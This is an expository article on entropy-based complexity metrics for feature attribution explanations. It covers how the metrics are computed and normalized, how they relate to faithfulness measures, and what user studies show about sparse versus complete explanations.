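# Complexity as a metric for attribution explanations: how concentration is measured and whether sparser explanations are more faithful

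## Feature attributions and how they are judged

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine learning model by giving each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. For a model that scores loan applications, the features might be income, age and existing debt. For an image classifier, they are usually pixels, and the attribution appears as a heatmap over the picture. Complexity metrics measure how concentrated these numbers are, and an attribution scores better when it rests on a handful of features than when it spreads its weight over all of them. Researchers often report these scores next to measures of faithfulness, which is how well an attribution reflects what the model does.

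Attributions need to be evaluated because the methods that produce them disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The true contributions of features in a trained network are unknown, so researchers judge attributions by properties they can compute.

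### The baseline and a worked example

A feature's contribution is meaningful only relative to an alternative. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) observe that people who blame an outcome on a cause implicitly compare it with what would have happened without that cause. Most models cannot accept an input with missing features, so an absent feature needs a stand-in value, called the baseline. Common choices are a black image, a vector of zeros or the average of the training data.

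A small linear model shows how this works. Let

f(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄

with the input x = (1, 1, 1, 1) and a baseline of zeros. The output is 10 at the input and 0 at the baseline. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 4, whatever values the other features have. The same step costs 3 for x₂, 2 for x₃ and 1 for x₄. The exact attributions are therefore (4, 3, 2, 1), and they add up to the full difference of 10. Few real models allow such a clean answer, which is why so many methods exist.

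### How the main methods work

Gradient saliency, which *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to image classifiers, takes the derivative of the output with respect to each feature. A pixel scores high if a tiny change in it would change the output a lot. Derivatives mislead where the model's output is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-feature network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at the baseline x = 0 to 1 at the input x = 2, but the slope at x = 2 is zero, so the model's only feature gets an attribution of zero.

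Their own method, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies by the distance that the feature has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

These values always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) introduces Expected Gradients, which averages the same calculation over many baselines drawn from the training data, so there is no need to choose a single baseline.

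DeepLIFT, described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network to the features. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the neurons of each earlier layer, keeping the total constant. Both are closely related to the gradient methods. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), an earlier paper on DeepLIFT, shows that LRP reduces to gradient times input when all activations are piecewise linear.

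SHAP comes from cooperative game theory. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines a feature's SHAP value as the change in the model's expected output when that feature becomes known, averaged over every order in which the features could become known. LIME switches off random groups of features, records the model's outputs and fits a simple linear model to them. The coefficients of this linear model are the attribution. LIME's fitting objective penalizes complexity, so it can give up some accuracy for a shorter explanation before any metric is applied.

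Grad-CAM works only on convolutional networks. It weights each feature map of a late convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score over that map, then sums the weighted maps and discards negative values to produce a coarse heatmap.

Nearly all of these methods agree on the worked example. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) proves that, on a linear model, gradient times input, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline, removal of single features and a common variant of LRP all return each feature's weight times its input value. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) extends the equivalence to other gradient methods, with Grad-CAM as an exception. Plain saliency returns just the weights, which gives the same result here because every input equals 1. For independent features, SHAP gives wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), where wᵢ is the weight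 and E[xᵢ] the feature's average, which is also (4, 3, 2, 1) if the averages are zero.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP can disagree when features interact. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f = min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of zeros. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley calculation behind SHAP gives each feature one half. Both attributions satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between them somewhat subjective. A complexity metric would place them at opposite ends of its scale, because Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to one feature while SHAP divides it equally.

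Changing the baseline can have the same effect within a single method. Sarpong and Commey consider f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients returns (½, ½). With the baseline (1, 0), it returns (0, 1) because only x₂ differs from its baseline value. The model and prediction are the same in both cases, so a complexity score means little unless its author also states the baseline.

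### Sensitivity, faithfulness and complexity

In *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020) proposed three criteria for a good attribution: low sensitivity, high faithfulness and low complexity.

Sensitivity is the maximum or average distance between the attribution at one input and the attributions at nearby inputs that receive the same prediction. Low sensitivity means similar cases get similar explanations. Bhatt and colleagues measure complexity as the entropy of the features' shares of the total absolute attribution. Other researchers measure the same concentration of attribution with the Gini index, a common measure of income inequality.

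Faithfulness takes more work, because it requires experiments on the model. Fix a subset size and draw many subsets S of that size. For each one, add up the attributions of its features, then reset those features to the baseline and record how far the output falls. The score is the Pearson correlation between the two quantities across subsets:

faithfulness = corr over S of ( Σ gᵢ for i in S , f(x) − f(x with S at baseline) )

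where gᵢ is the attribution of feature i. The simplest version removes one feature at a time. On the worked example it gives:

| Feature set to zero | Attribution | Output afterwards | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| x₂ | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| x₃ | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| x₄ | 1 | 9 | 1 |

The attributions match the falls exactly, so the correlation is 1. Reversing the attributions to (1, 2, 3, 4) gives −1. An attribution of (10, 0, 0, 0), which gives weight only to the most important feature, still has a correlation of 15/(√75 × √5), or about 0.77.

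An explanation can have a correlation of 1 and still misstate how much each feature matters, because adding a constant to every attribution leaves the score unchanged. For example, (3, 2, 1, 0) also scores 1, even though it assigns 0 to a feature whose removal lowers the model's output by a full point. The correlation is undefined when all attributions are equal, because one of the two quantities being correlated never varies. Bhatt and colleagues say that an explanation with equal attributions would be complex "even if it is faithful", but their own score cannot measure its faithfulness.

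*What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a survey of explanation metrics, separates measures of this relative kind from stricter ones that compare actual magnitudes. Infidelity, from Yeh and colleagues, is one of the stricter measures. It averages the squared difference between the change the attribution predicts and the change that occurs. When features are removed one at a time, infidelity is 0 for (4, 3, 2, 1), 1 for (3, 2, 1, 0) and 12.5 for (10, 0, 0, 0).

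On real networks, the choice of baseline affects the faithfulness test as much as it affects the attribution. Bhatt and colleagues trained a network to predict sepsis from MIMIC, a database of intensive-care records, and scored six methods by removing 20 features at a time. With a baseline of zeros, gradient saliency came last at 0.28 and Integrated Gradients came first at 0.68. With the training average as the baseline, gradient saliency came first at 0.63 and Integrated Gradients fell to 0.51. The number of features removed also had a large effect. With a baseline of zeros, DeepLIFT scored 0.84 on the same data with 10 features removed and 0.43 with 20. A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without these settings, and small differences between methods probably deserve little weight.

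### Deletion and insertion

Deletion and insertion tests use only the ranking of the features. A deletion test resets features to the baseline one at a time, from highest attribution to lowest, and plots the model's output as it falls. An insertion test starts from the baseline and restores features in the same order. The score is the area under each curve. A good ranking gives a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion.

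In the worked example, deleting the features with the largest attribution first lowers the output from 10 to 6, 3, 1 and then 0. With both axes scaled to run from 0 to 1, the area under the curve is 0.375. Deleting them in reverse order gives outputs of 10, 9, 7, 4 and 0 and an area of 0.625, while a random order averages 0.5. Inserting the features with the largest attribution first also gives 0.625. Squaring the attributions to (16, 9, 4, 1) makes them more concentrated but changes neither curve, because the order stays the same.

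Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues developed for text models, amount to stopping these tests at a chosen point. Comprehensiveness is the change in output after removing the top features, and sufficiency is the change after keeping only those. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better. In the example, the top two features have a comprehensiveness of 7 and a sufficiency of 3.

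In any removal test, the model's output may fall simply because the altered input is unlike the training data, as a photograph with a few hundred black pixels scattered over it would be. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection in 2017, adding that it is less of a concern for linear models, where removing a feature causes no strange interactions. They could not think of an empirical test that separated the effects of altering the data from flaws in the model or the attribution method, so they turned to axioms.

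Hooker and colleagues answered the objection with ROAR (Remove and Retrain). It masks the top-ranked features throughout the dataset, trains a fresh model on the masked data and checks whether accuracy drops more than it does after random masking. Retraining makes the masked inputs familiar to the model, but every point on the curve requires a full training run, and the new model is no longer the one the attribution was meant to explain. ROAD (Remove and Debias) avoids retraining by filling each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. The filled image stays closer to the training data, and the shape of the removed area reveals less about which pixels the attribution ranked highest.

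These measures are not interchangeable. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly, and the best method on one was often the worst on another. A claim that one explanation is more faithful than another therefore applies only to the test used.

### Two properties with different inputs

Every faithfulness test requires running the model on altered inputs, but a complexity score can be computed from the attribution values alone, without knowing the model or which feature each value belongs to. The correct attribution (4, 3, 2, 1) and its reverse (1, 2, 3, 4) therefore have the same complexity, although the reverse has a faithfulness correlation of −1.

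Complexity and faithfulness scores are not mathematically linked, so if sparser attributions do tend to be more faithful, the reason must lie in the models or the attribution methods. One possible reason is noise. Bhatt and colleagues remark that many gradient-based methods fit to noise, and if the small weights on hundreds of irrelevant pixels are mostly noise, removing them could improve both scores. But some models use many features, and an attribution that includes only a few of them leaves out part of how the model reached its output. Subhash and colleagues note that simplicity is often in tension with accuracy about the model's decision process.

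## Why simpler explanations are said to be better

Researchers give three main reasons for preferring simple explanations. People can take in only a few items at a time. Good explanations leave out whatever made no difference to the outcome. And small attributions are often noise, so removing them should make an attribution reflect the model more accurately. Only the third is a reason to expect simpler attributions to be more faithful.

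The arguments for simpler explanations are easy to confuse. Bhatt and colleagues justify their complexity criterion by saying that humans cannot process much information at once, and that some have therefore argued for minimal explanations with only relevant and representative features. The work they cite, by the philosophers Batterman and Rice, is about what a scientific model can leave out and still explain a phenomenon, a question that has little to do with human memory.

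### Limited attention

Papers on complexity metrics give the cognitive argument most readily. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) use it to justify scoring attributions by their entropy. They add that showing only the top few features is not enough, because the weights of those features should also differ clearly from one another.

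People who argue for simpler explanations on psychological grounds usually cite George Miller's 1956 claim that people can hold about seven items in working memory. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen et al., 2019) points out that one item can be a complex chunk. For example, the letters CIAFBINSA are easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA than one by one. The number of features is therefore only a rough guide to how hard an explanation is to understand. A doctor may read five blood values as one familiar pattern, and a person looking at a heatmap sees the outline of a dog rather than several hundred separate pixels.

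Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the cognitive effort needed to understand an explanation, but they concede that the formulas in use all measure some notion of size.

However researchers measure ease of reading, a wrong explanation with two features is as easy to read as a correct one with two features. The cognitive argument therefore gives no reason to think that simpler explanations are more faithful.

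### Leaving out what makes no difference

The epistemic argument would apply even to a reader with unlimited memory. An explanation of why the pressure in a sealed container rises with temperature does not list the positions of the gas molecules, because almost any arrangement would have given the same pressure. Adding the positions would make the explanation worse, since it would suggest that they mattered.

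*On quantitative aspects of model interpretability* (Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez, 2020) draws on a philosophical account by Ylikoski and Kuorikoski that breaks this idea into several dimensions. The account treats non-sensitivity (how robust an explanation is to unimportant details) and cognitive salience (how easily a person can grasp it) as separate virtues. It also includes factual accuracy (how detailed the explanation is) and degree of integration (how widely it applies).

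The dimensions can conflict. Sorting incomes into three broad bands makes an explanation easier to grasp and lets it cover more applicants, but loses detail. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez accept the same trade-off in their metric, effective complexity, which counts how many top-ranked features must stay fixed to keep the prediction roughly the same. Features left out of the count may still have small effects, so an explanation with a low score loses some factual accuracy. If anything, this version of the argument implies that simpler explanations are less faithful.

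Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez cite experimental psychology studies by Tania Lombrozo in which the explanations people generally considered good were simple and broad. Lage and colleagues cite her 2007 finding that people prefer explanations that are both simple and highly probable. These results help explain why people find a short attribution convincing, but people can also find a false explanation convincing.

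Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez identify the main difficulty in applying this literature to machine learning. The philosophical and psychological accounts leave out fidelity because they assume that the explanation is true, since discussing the merits of a false one would make no sense epistemologically. Choosing the simplest of several true explanations is fairly safe, but a computed attribution is often only an approximation of the model, and nobody knows in advance how good it is.

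In the worked example, the attribution (0, 0, 0, 10) is as simple as possible, but it gives all the credit to x₄, the least important feature, and its faithfulness correlation is about −0.77. Someone choosing among candidate attributions by simplicity alone could easily pick this one.

An experiment by Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez shows how a false attribution can pass unnoticed. They trained a small decision tree to identify which of 12 copyists wrote a passage of the Avila Bible, using ten measurements of the handwriting. Because the tree's rules were visible, they could check LIME's explanation of one prediction against them. With the original measurements, LIME gave the highest ranks to the features the tree used and correctly showed which counted for and against the prediction. The researchers then overwrote three randomly chosen features with a value far outside the data. LIME's explanation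 was now wrong about whether some features counted for or against the prediction, yet R², its own measure of how well it fit the tree, rose from 0.13 to 0.39.

### Small attributions as noise

The argument from noise is about errors that the attribution method makes. Deleting these errors could matter a lot for images, where an error of 0.01 on each of 1,000 irrelevant pixels adds up to 10, which equals the total of the true attributions in the worked example.

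Deleting the small values makes an attribution more faithful if they are noise and less faithful if they reflect real effects. Suppose the model were f(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ and a noisy method returned (4, 3, 0.5, 0.5). Setting the last two values to zero gives the exact answer and lowers infidelity, the squared-error measure of faithfulness, from 0.125 to 0. In the original model, where x₃ and x₄ have real effects, the same deletion turns (4, 3, 2, 1) into (4, 3, 0, 0) and raises infidelity from 0 to 1.25. Both deletions produce the same attribution and therefore the same complexity score.

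How simple a faithful explanation can be depends on the structure of the model. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown et al., 2024) describes two extremes. One model takes 100 inputs but bases its output only on whether the first exceeds a threshold, so a one-feature explanation is completely faithful. The other is a table with a different output for every combination of the 100 inputs, so a faithful explanation has to include all 100 inputs. The argument from noise is strong for models like the threshold rule but fails for models like the table. Most trained networks presumably lie between these extremes, and researchers rarely know where.

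Reducing noise can also make an attribution more complex. Bhatt and colleagues suggest averaging the attributions of several methods, and they prove that the average is typically no further from the ideal attribution than the individual methods are on average. But they also give an example in which two attributions, (−1, 0) and (0, 1), each rest on a single feature, while the average, (−0.5, 0.5), is as spread out as an attribution over two features can be. A complexity score alone is therefore not enough to tell whether an attempt to remove noise has worked.

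### User studies of explanation length

If the cognitive argument is right, people should do better with shorter explanations. User studies support this for speed and ease of use, but the results for accuracy depend on the task.

Lage and colleagues ran the most direct test of explanation length. They wrote sets of if-then rules and presented them as coming from a machine learning system. Because the study used rules, its results apply to feature attributions only by analogy. The rules recommended meals or medicines for aliens, so participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. In the experiments on length, the rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each rule's output had 2 or 5 terms. Participants had to predict the system's recommendation, check a given recommendation, or decide whether a change in the input would change the answer. After screening, 59 people remained in the meal version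 and 69 in the medicine version.

Each extra line in a rule set added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, or eight to nine seconds between the shortest and longest sets. After correction for multiple tests, this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two versions. In both versions, people also rated longer rule sets as harder to use, with 10-line sets rated about 0.4 points harder than 2-line sets on a five-point scale. Accuracy did not change significantly. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, which they think made any effect of length appear in response times rather than accuracy. They also warn that online workers earn more per hour when they finish faster, so the ratings may partly reflect pay.

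New concepts slowed readers more than length did. In a separate experiment, Lage and colleagues varied the number of new concepts readers had to work through, such as a named combination of symptoms, and each one added about six seconds. People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules defined these concepts on separate lines than when they included the same conditions in longer lines. Repeating a term had no significant effect. A score that only counts elements would miss most of these differences.

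*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. In the first three experiments, the model itself used either two features or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. All participants saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models made the same rounded prediction for almost every apartment. Because visible coefficients describe a linear model exactly, this design compares a short and a long explanation that are both true.

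In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were clearly the best at predicting the model's output. Those who saw all eight coefficients were the worst, behind even those who saw none. The second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

Being able to predict the model did not lead to better decisions. People generally made worse estimates than the model, so following it more closely would have helped them. But those with the visible two-feature model followed it no more closely than those with the hidden eight-feature model. In the third experiment, 1,000 people made a first guess before seeing the model's prediction, and again the groups did not differ in how far they moved towards it.

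In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected one of its mistakes less than people who could not. The model valued each bathroom at $350,000, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra information distracted people from the odd layout. A fourth experiment supports this explanation, because the difference disappeared when a message warned participants that the apartment was unusual. The number of features had no strong effect on how well people caught the error.

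### Sparse attributions against complete ones

In both studies the shorter explanation was correct. Nofshin and colleagues instead tested what happens when shortening an attribution makes it less accurate. They built some attributions to be as faithful as possible, and others to be as faithful as possible while setting some features to zero. Participants again worked with aliens, and the attributions appeared as advice from an "alien researcher". Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks, and the median number of people per condition was only 10.

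In one task, participants had to decide whether a doctor had used a forbidden trait, the alien's glow, to make a diagnosis. Glow often had a small influence, with an attribution of around 0.05. People with faithful attributions did significantly better than people with sparse ones, because the sparse attributions could set this value to zero. One participant with sparse attributions noticed the problem, writing that the researcher "seems to think Glow was 0 even in the non-compliant examples".

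In another task, participants predicted whether the system would diagnose an alien as healthy or sick. They had to multiply each measurement by its attribution and add up the results, so fewer features meant less arithmetic. The researchers also chose a function that a sparse attribution could describe faithfully. They expected sparse attributions to help mainly under time pressure, and they report that sparse attributions did help when participants worked against a timer. However, the results for all participants combined show no significant difference, and the groups were small, so the timed result is tentative.

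Nofshin and colleagues suggest that time pressure may explain why earlier studies disagreed about the value of short explanations. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey by Rong and colleagues, who found that user studies often reach inconsistent results on trust, understanding and task performance, and who attribute this mainly to differences in method.

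The explanation length people prefer can also differ from the length that gives the best performance. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) cites a study by Ramaswamy and colleagues on explanations built from concepts, which are human-readable properties of an image. The largest share of participants preferred explanations with fewer than 16 concepts, but accuracy was highest with at most 8. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a strict upper limit of 32.

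### Sparse heatmaps

Researchers often extend the cognitive argument from lists of features to heatmaps. *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025), for example, scores heatmaps with the Gini index, which is higher when attribution is more concentrated, and states that sparser explanations are more comprehensible and human-friendly.

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, showed people heatmaps of differing sparsity. They compared gradient saliency maps from three kinds of image classifier. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which uses images altered, within a bound, to raise the model's loss as much as possible. The third combined adversarial training with a filter that smooths the network's internal feature maps. Sixty-five graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer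 vision each rated 60 maps without knowing which model had produced them.

| Training | Gini index, Fashion-MNIST | Gini index, CIFAR-10 | Sufficient information (1–5) | Trust (1–5) | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.54 | 0.49 | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Adversarial | 0.74 | 0.68 | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Adversarial with smoothing | 0.73 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

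The most diffuse maps ranked last on every rating, which fits the cognitive argument, but the sparsest maps did not rank first. Smoothing barely changed the Gini index, but it more than doubled the number of people who chose the maps as the most comprehensible. Participants described the unsmoothed adversarial maps as "sharper but incomplete" and complained that they missed structure around the object. The Gini index ignores where pixels are located, which compactness metrics try to take into account.

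The study measured only opinions and gave participants no task, so it cannot show whether sparser maps made them faster or more accurate. The maps also came from different models, which makes the trust ratings hard to interpret. Participants least trusted the classifiers with ordinary training, although these were the most accurate on unaltered images, at 90.9% on CIFAR-10 against 80.5% and 80.8% for the other two.

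Participants often called the diffuse maps "too noisy" or said that they highlighted irrelevant pixels. These comments are weak evidence for the argument from noise, because people looking at a heatmap can judge only whether a pixel seems relevant to them. If a classifier relies on the grass behind a cow, a map that shows this would look noisy but describe the model correctly.

### When a longer explanation is better

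Nofshin and colleagues argue that the right balance between complexity and fidelity depends on the task. A loan applicant who wants to know what to change before reapplying probably needs only the few most influential factors, while an employee checking whether the same system used gender or race needs every factor, however small. Their experiment with the forbidden trait supports this argument.

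Earlier studies that Lage and colleagues review also found benefits in detail. Kulesza and colleagues varied the completeness of a recommendation system's explanations and found that completeness mattered for forming an accurate picture of how the system worked. In clinical decision support, however, Bussone and colleagues found that overly detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none at all, prevented this over-reliance but lowered trust.

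Subhash and colleagues give the example of a scientist studying a model that accurately predicts protein interactions. The scientist is looking for discoveries and may be willing to spend a long time on a long explanation, so limited attention matters less. The scientist also cannot safely drop details that seem unimportant, because nobody yet knows which ones are. Some noise is tolerable, because domain knowledge can help to weed out a feature that the explanation includes by mistake, but a real interaction that the explanation omits may stay hidden.

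## Complexity as the entropy of feature contributions

Bhatt and colleagues quantify the preference for few features by treating an attribution as a probability distribution and computing its Shannon entropy, which measures how unpredictable a random draw is. Each feature's probability of being drawn is its share of the attribution. Entropy is low when one feature holds nearly all the weight, because the draw is easy to guess, and high when the weight is spread evenly.

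### Computing the score

The first step takes the absolute value of each attribution gᵢ and divides it by the sum of all the absolute values. The result is the feature's fractional contribution pᵢ:

pᵢ = |gᵢ| / Σⱼ |gⱼ|

The entropy of these fractions, with the natural logarithm, is the complexity score:

complexity = − Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

A feature with a share of zero adds nothing to the sum. On the worked example the calculation runs as follows:

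| Feature | Attribution | Fractional contribution p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 | 0.4 | 0.367 |
| x₂ | 3 | 0.3 | 0.361 |
| x₃ | 2 | 0.2 | 0.322 |
| x₄ | 1 | 0.1 | 0.230 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 1.28 |

Lower scores are better. An attribution with a single non-zero feature, such as (10, 0, 0, 0), scores 0. Four equal contributions score ln 4, or about 1.39, the maximum for four features.

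The score is easier to interpret after raising e to its power. For the worked example, e^1.28 is about 3.6, so the attribution is as complex as one split equally among 3.6 features. That is close to the maximum of 4, even though x₁ contributes four times as much as x₄. Entropy falls slowly at moderate levels of concentration. An attribution of (7, 1, 1, 1), with 70% of the weight on one feature, still scores 0.94, about two thirds of the maximum entropy.

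Complexity is undefined when every attribution is zero, because computing the fractions would mean dividing by zero. Beexai, a toolkit for evaluating explanations, adds a tiny constant to the denominator, so an all-zero attribution scores 0, the best possible result. Gradient saliency produces such attributions wherever the model's output is flat.

### Comparing inputs with different numbers of features

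For d features, the score ranges from 0 to ln d. This maximum is 2.30 for 10 features, 4.61 for 100, and 10.82 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels. A score of 1.39 is therefore the worst possible for a model with four inputs, but for the image it means the attribution is about as concentrated as one spread equally over four pixels.

The problem arises within a single dataset when inputs vary in length. Sun and colleagues give the unnormalized formula for text, where the maximum score is 3.00 for a 20-token passage and 5.30 for a 200-token passage. An average of such scores therefore depends on the length of the texts as well as on how concentrated the attributions are.

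Dividing the entropy by ln d puts every score between 0 and 1. The worked example then scores 1.28/1.39, or 0.92. *DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) makes this correction because scanned documents contain different numbers of words. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of explanation methods for models that combine text and images, describes the same division in Ilinykh and Dobnik's work on how widely a model spreads its attention.

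Dividing the entropy by ln d also changes what the score measures. Ten equal contributions have an entropy of 2.30 whether the model has 10 inputs or 50,176, but the divided score is 1.00 in the first case and 0.21 in the second. A reader must take in ten features in both cases, so the undivided score is arguably better if the concern is readers' limited attention. The divided score suits comparisons of how selective attributions are across datasets, although anyone can lower it by adding inputs that receive no attribution.

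The beexai code divides the entropy by the number of features, d, instead of by log d, which gives 0.32 for the worked example. Scores are still not comparable across different numbers of features, because the maximum is 0.35 for 4 features but only 0.05 for 100.

The score also depends on what counts as a feature. Merging x₁ with x₂ and x₃ with x₄ turns (4, 3, 2, 1) into (7, 3), which lowers the entropy from 1.28 to 0.61 and the divided score from 0.92 to 0.88. Saifullah and colleagues point out that methods which remove whole groups of inputs produce coarser explanations with lower complexity scores, while gradient methods give a separate value to every input. They make the comparison fair by first adding up all attributions by word and by image patch.

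### Scores on tabular data

Bhatt and colleagues used the undivided score to compare SHAP with a method of their own, Aggregate Valuation of Antecedents (AVA). AVA explains a case by averaging the SHAP values of its nearest neighbours in the data, with more weight on closer ones. They designed it to lower sensitivity, and it did so on all three datasets. Its effect on complexity was mixed:

| Dataset | Task | SHAP | AVA | Maximum (assumed inputs) |
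|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income from census data | 1.94 ± 0.26 | 1.93 ± 0.24 | 2.64 (14) |
| Iris | Species of a flower | 1.36 ± 0.36 | 1.24 ± 0.32 | 1.39 (4) |
| MIMIC | Sepsis in intensive care | 2.33 ± 0.23 | 2.61 ± 0.29 | 2.83 (17) |

The last column is needed to compare SHAP's scores across datasets. SHAP's lowest score is 1.36, on Iris, but Iris has only four features, so this is 98% of the maximum. The average explanation spread its weight almost evenly over all four. AVA's score on Iris was 89% of the maximum.

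The maximum is less certain for the other two datasets. Adult has 14 attributes in its original form, which would put SHAP at 74% of the maximum. Several are categorical, such as occupation, and the percentage would be lower if the network had a separate input for each category. For MIMIC, Bhatt and colleagues say they extracted 17 features, which would put SHAP at 82% and AVA at 92%. But their faithfulness test on the same dataset removed 20 features at a time, so the network probably had more than 17 inputs.

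The margins on Iris are also puzzling. The scores average 1.36 and must lie between 0 and 1.39, so their standard deviation cannot be above about 0.2. The reported ±0.36 must be either a mistake or something other than a standard deviation. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that AVA explanations are slightly less complex when there are few features, but the evidence for this is weak because the difference on Adult is 0.01 and the margins on Iris are doubtful.

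The increase on MIMIC is easier to explain. When neighbouring cases have attributions with the same signs, averaging them gives an attribution at least as complex as the mean of their individual complexities, because the weight falls on different features in different neighbours. Averaging lowers complexity mainly when opposite signs cancel. For example, (3, 1) and (3, −1) each have an entropy of 0.56, but their average, (3, 0), has an entropy of 0. Such cancellation may have occurred on Iris.

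### What the score discards

Taking absolute values removes the sign of each contribution. The attribution (4, 3, −2, −1) scores 1.28, the same as (4, 3, 2, 1), although two of its features count against the prediction. A rejected loan applicant would want to know which features those were, and a mixture of supporting and opposing features is arguably harder to understand than features that all have the same sign.

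Dividing by the sum makes the score independent of the attributions' total size. Multiplying (4, 3, 2, 1) by 0.01 gives (0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01), which also scores 1.28. The original attributions account for a change of 10 in the output, and the scaled ones account for a change of 0.1, which might be too small to need explaining.

Adding up the terms removes the identity of the features, which is why the exact attribution and its reverse both score 1.28.

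For images, the Xplique toolkit discards information even earlier. According to its documentation page *Complexity*, it averages the colour channels before computing the entropy. A pixel with attributions of +1 for red and −1 for green would then average to zero and add nothing to the score.

### Many small values

Small attributions raise the entropy out of proportion to their size. A feature with a share p adds p × ln(1/p) to the entropy, and the multiplier ln(1/p) is 0.92 for a share of 0.4 but 7.6 for a share of 0.0005.

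Adding 1,000 irrelevant inputs to the worked example, each with a noisy attribution of 0.01, raises the entropy from 1.28 to 4.79, which corresponds to about 120 equally important features. On a heatmap with an ordinary colour scale, these added values would be almost invisible.

Tova A's blog post *Cleaning Up Complexity* describes what looks like a case of this. A heatmap that appeared sharp and focused scored as more complex than one that appeared noisy, which the post attributes to a low, non-zero background across the whole image. It suggests subtracting a low percentile of the values from every pixel and setting any negative results to zero. The post gives no scores and compares only two methods, but the arithmetic supports its reasoning, since subtracting 0.01 from every value in the example above brings the entropy back to 1.28.

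The subtraction is a mistake if the small values it deletes reflect real effects. The result also depends on the percentile, which the evaluator is free to choose.

### Rescaling before scoring

Evaluators often rescale attributions so that different methods share a common range. Min–max rescaling subtracts the smallest value and then divides by the difference between the largest and the smallest. Only the subtraction changes the entropy. For example, the rescaling turns (4, 3, 2, 1) into (1, 0.67, 0.33, 0), and the entropy falls from 1.28 to 1.01. The explanation looks simpler only because the rescaling set the attribution of x₄ to zero, even though the model uses that feature.

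On attributions with both signs, the same operation can have the opposite effect. For example, if one pixel in a 100-pixel image has an attribution of +1, one has −1 and the other 98 have 0, the entropy of the absolute values is ln 2, or 15% of the maximum. Rescaling without first taking absolute values moves −1 to 0 and every 0 to 0.5, so the 98 irrelevant pixels hold nearly all the weight and the entropy rises to 99.7% of the maximum.

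A similar effect may explain the scores in Myana, Jha and Wu's *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026). They compared six attribution methods on six image classifiers and computed the entropy from greyscale renderings of the attributions, with whole-number values from 0 to 255. Four methods, including Integrated Gradients, scored between 0.9965 and 0.9984 of the maximum on every classifier. All four can give negative attributions, and a rendering that shows the most negative value as black would show zero as grey. The other two methods use weights that cannot be negative, and they scored 0.89 and 0.87 on one of the classifiers, ResNet101. If this explanation is right, the gap between the two groups partly reflects how the researchers drew the maps.

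*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods for image classifiers, avoids this problem. It takes absolute values first and then applies min–max rescaling to every heatmap, so that differences of scale do not affect the metrics. Entropy does not need the rescaling, because its formula already divides by the total. Rescaling does not change the entropy if the smallest absolute value is zero, but otherwise lowers it.

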